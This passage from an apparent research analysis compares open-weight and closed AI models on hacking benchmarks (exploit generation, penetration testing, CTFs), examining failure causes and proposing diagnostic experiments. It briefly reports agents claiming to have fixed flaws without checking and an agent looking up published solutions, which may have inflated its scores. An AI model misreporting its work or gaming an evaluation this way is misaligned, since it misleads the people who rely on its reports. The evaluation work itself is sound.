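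If the risk of failure is constant over time, succeeding at a one-hour task four times out of four is as hard as succeeding once at a four-hour task, so requiring four successes should make a model's 50% horizon four times shorter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon became only about 2.3 times shorter. In another analysis Zhao cites, all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

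Models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly rather than at random. For five frontier models on an older version of METR's tasks, Zhao's results count against a risk of failure that stays constant or falls during a task, under assumptions that can't be tested with the data. On the newer version, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Either a rising risk or tasks that are harder than their length suggests would explain the older results, so they don't favour either security knowledge or sustained agent work as the explanation for the gap. Most of METR's tasks are also outside security.

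### Why agents fail

Researchers have also read the records of failed attacks and labelled what went wrong. A common type of failure explains the gap only if open-weight models fail that way more often than closed ones, so the most useful studies label failures from both.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MazeRunner*, ran Anthropic's closed Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 on ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. All ten machines appeared after the models' training data ended. Each model worked in three scaffolds, with at most 20 million tokens per run. The researchers labelled the 28 runs of each model that failed to gain full control of the machine, and a run could have several causes of failure:

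| Cause of failure | Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning | 50% | 54% |
| Forgetting a clue found earlier | 21% | 14% |
| Giving up too soon | 32% | 11% |
| Faulty code or exploit | 25% | 50% |
| Failure to find information | 0% | 7% |

Planning errors were about equally common in both models. The closed model forgot clues and gave up more often, while the open-weight model wrote faulty code or exploits twice as often. The open-weight model therefore seems to have had more trouble carrying out individual steps than keeping a long attack going. But with only 28 runs each, two equally able models would differ this much on faulty code about one time in ten, and the same is true of giving up.

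Li and colleagues' scaffold, MazeRunner, keeps a permanent list of tasks and clues and uses a separate agent to review failures. If weak sustained work were holding back the open-weight model, V3.2, this help should have benefited it more than the closed model, Sonnet 4.5. V3.2 gained about half as much, going from 33% of steps completed in Claude Code to 40% in MazeRunner, while Sonnet 4.5 went from 34% to 48%. Sonnet 4.5 was not one of the strongest closed models at hacking, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about the gap at the frontier.

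Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, tested what happens when an agent gets help with one stage. They gave agents known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels and asked for a specific effect that would be useful in an exploit. In one version, the agent got only a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. In the other, it also got an example program that used the flaw. The Linux results for three models were:

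| Model | Scaffold | Solved without the example | Solved with the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (closed) | Claude Code | 14 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | OpenCode | 4 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | OpenCode | 0 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

The scaffold matters, since Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 tasks with the example in Claude Code. But when both models used the same scaffold, the example still helped Sonnet 4.6 more than Kimi K2.5. If Kimi K2.5 had struggled only to trigger the flaws, the example should have solved most of its problem. Without the example, Kimi K2.5 triggered a flaw on four tasks and never got the required effect, while Opus 4.6 triggered one on 21 tasks and got the effect on 14. Kimi K2.5 therefore seems to have lacked skill at more than one stage, although the weaker models also often stopped before using all their allowed tool calls. Kimi K2.5 is an early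 2026 model, so these results may not apply to Kimi K3.

Studies that tested only closed models also found many planning failures. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, sorted 200 failed runs into two groups. In 42% of the runs, the agent lacked a tool or knowledge it needed, or used a tool incorrectly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but lost information, pursued the wrong lead for too long or failed to connect the stages of an attack.

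Better tools fixed 68% of the failures on web exercises of one to three steps, but 79% of the failures persisted on a network of five computers, where an attack takes five to ten steps. Deng and colleagues built their own agent around GPT-5.2. Better tools raised its score on the web exercises from 54% to 68% but did not help on the network. Adding planning and memory let it take over four computers instead of two. Li and colleagues caution that this agent sometimes looked up published solutions online, which could have inflated its scores.

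Deng and colleagues found that planning failures had much the same cause whichever model ran the agent. If so, these failures lower every model's score on long attacks but do little to explain why open-weight models trail. In the earlier *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), agents of several designs similarly got stuck in loops, lost context and misused tools.

More time does not always help closed models. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave nine closed models 88 reverse-engineering challenges and recorded how far each run got through eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the answer. On the hard challenges, the agents usually mapped the program's structure but couldn't work out what it did. Few of these runs succeeded when given larger budgets, prompts to keep trying or more reasoning. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), the best agents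 solved 19 of 30 web challenges, and all the agents failed on the same types of flaw, regardless of model or scaffold.

Shi and colleagues read 200 of Opus 4.5's attempts to find and fix flaws. Some failed because the model lacked specialist knowledge of subjects such as cryptography or processor emulation, and others because long outputs had filled its context. Some agents also claimed to have fixed a flaw without checking. That would be a serious weakness in a long attack, where later steps depend on earlier ones.

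### Whether knowledge is what's missing

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that models often knew the right technique but failed because a tool was missing or because they didn't adjust their approach after an error. This suggests that textbook security knowledge was not the main limit even in 2025.

Specialist knowledge may still be part of the shortfall. *KryptoPilot* (2026) tested agents on hard cryptography challenges with no extra material, with abstracts of relevant research papers, or with the full papers. Abstracts helped little and sometimes misled the agents, while full papers gave them the details they needed to build a working attack.

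In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, the evidence instead favours weak agent work as the explanation for that model's shortfall. Most of its failures were general ones, such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues also gave the model a web browser, but even after training on hacking challenges, it didn't try to use it 74% of the time. Browsing turned up information that helped only 4% of the time. This could mean that the model had the knowledge it needed, or that it was bad at recognising what it didn't know.

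GLM-5.3 offers the best evidence about knowledge from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns most of its facts from a vast amount of text. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, but the newer model does far better at both exploits and long software tasks. Gaps in the base model's knowledge therefore can't be the main reason GLM-5.2 built almost no complete exploits. Further training either taught the model to use knowledge it already had or supplied what was missing.

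Z.ai's own scores on the *GLM-5.3* model card fit the idea that the model got better mainly at using what it knew. On SWE-Marathon, a test of very long software projects, the score rose from 19.4% to 42.5%, which roughly triples the odds of success. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions which the models answered using tools, it rose from 54.7% to 62.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. The comparison is rough because tools can make up for missing knowledge and the two tests differ in many other ways.

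GLM-5.3 doesn't settle whether GLM-5.2 lacked security skill or struggled with long tasks, because Z.ai trained the newer model on both. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai's training environments went beyond isolated programming exercises to whole workflows. Axios had reported that the training included deliberate practice at finding flaws. If exploit scores had still doubled after training only on long software projects, that would have been strong evidence that weak agent work had held GLM-5.2 back.

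The results for GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the older models don't all point to the same cause. GLM-5.2 did relatively well on short hacking tasks and at recognising flaws but fell behind on long tasks, including those outside security. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in general ability but weak on the hardest levels of the exploit ladder. In the failed attacks that Li and colleagues labelled, the open-weight model's clearest weakness was faulty code, which would hurt it on software projects as well as attacks. Mistakes in individual steps may therefore explain more of the gap than forgetting or giving up, and such mistakes add up over a long task.

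### Experiments that would separate the causes

The easiest check, which would need no new runs, is for UK AISI to publish the step at which each of its ten GLM-5.2 runs ended. If GLM-5.2 had the same chance of passing every step and averaged 11 steps, that chance would be about 92%, and only about one run in ten would end within one step of step 11. The probability of five or more of the ten runs ending there would be about 0.1%. Such a result would therefore suggest that the model had met a specific obstacle, though the step alone wouldn't show whether it lacked a skill or its record of the run had grown too long.

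Starting runs midway would answer that question. Testers could save the simulated network after step 11, with all the access the agent has gained, and start new GLM-5.2 agents from there. One group would get a short list of the passwords and machines found so far, and the other would get the full record of the earlier steps. If the model passed step 12 with the list but not with the full record, the length of the record would be the problem. If it failed with both, it probably lacks a skill. Ten runs per group would be enough to detect a large difference, because if both groups were equally likely to succeed, a split as wide as eight successes against two would happen only about 2% of the time.

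A person who picks out the important passwords for the list does some of the model's work, so Opus 4.6 should get the same list. Testers could also let one model take over from the other at step 11. If GLM-5.2 stalled even after Opus 4.6 had done the earlier steps, poor early work could not be the reason.

Testers could also give both models a hint for a single step and see how far each gets afterwards. If one hint at step 12 took GLM-5.2 as far as Opus 4.6, one missing skill would explain most of the difference. If GLM-5.2 stalled again two steps later, it would either lack several skills or be losing track of the task. A hint also saves tokens, so some runs should get extra tokens and no hint for comparison. Hints can matter a great deal, since no model solved any of OpenAI's simulated networks without them.

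To avoid penalising models that write a lot, testers could raise the token limit for every model until none improves, and report the number of turns as well as tokens. If Kimi K3 then caught up with the closed models on The Last Ones, the token limit had been holding it back. If it still stopped at the same step with tokens left, the limit was not the problem.

Testers could vary the help a model gets with memory and planning in the same way. When Li and colleagues removed MazeRunner's store of tasks and clues, the share of steps that GPT-5.2 completed on five machines fell from 73.5% to 58.8%. Removing the agent that reviews failures cut the share to 51.5%. Repeating these tests with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 and a current closed model would show whether open-weight models depend more on such help.

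Zhao's proposal to run the same task at several lengths would work for security too. Testers could build short, medium and long versions of one network attack, each ending with the same difficult step. If an open-weight model passed that step in the short version but not in the long one, while a closed model passed it in both, the open-weight model's shortfall would be in sustained work. If it failed the step in all three versions, it would lack the security skill.
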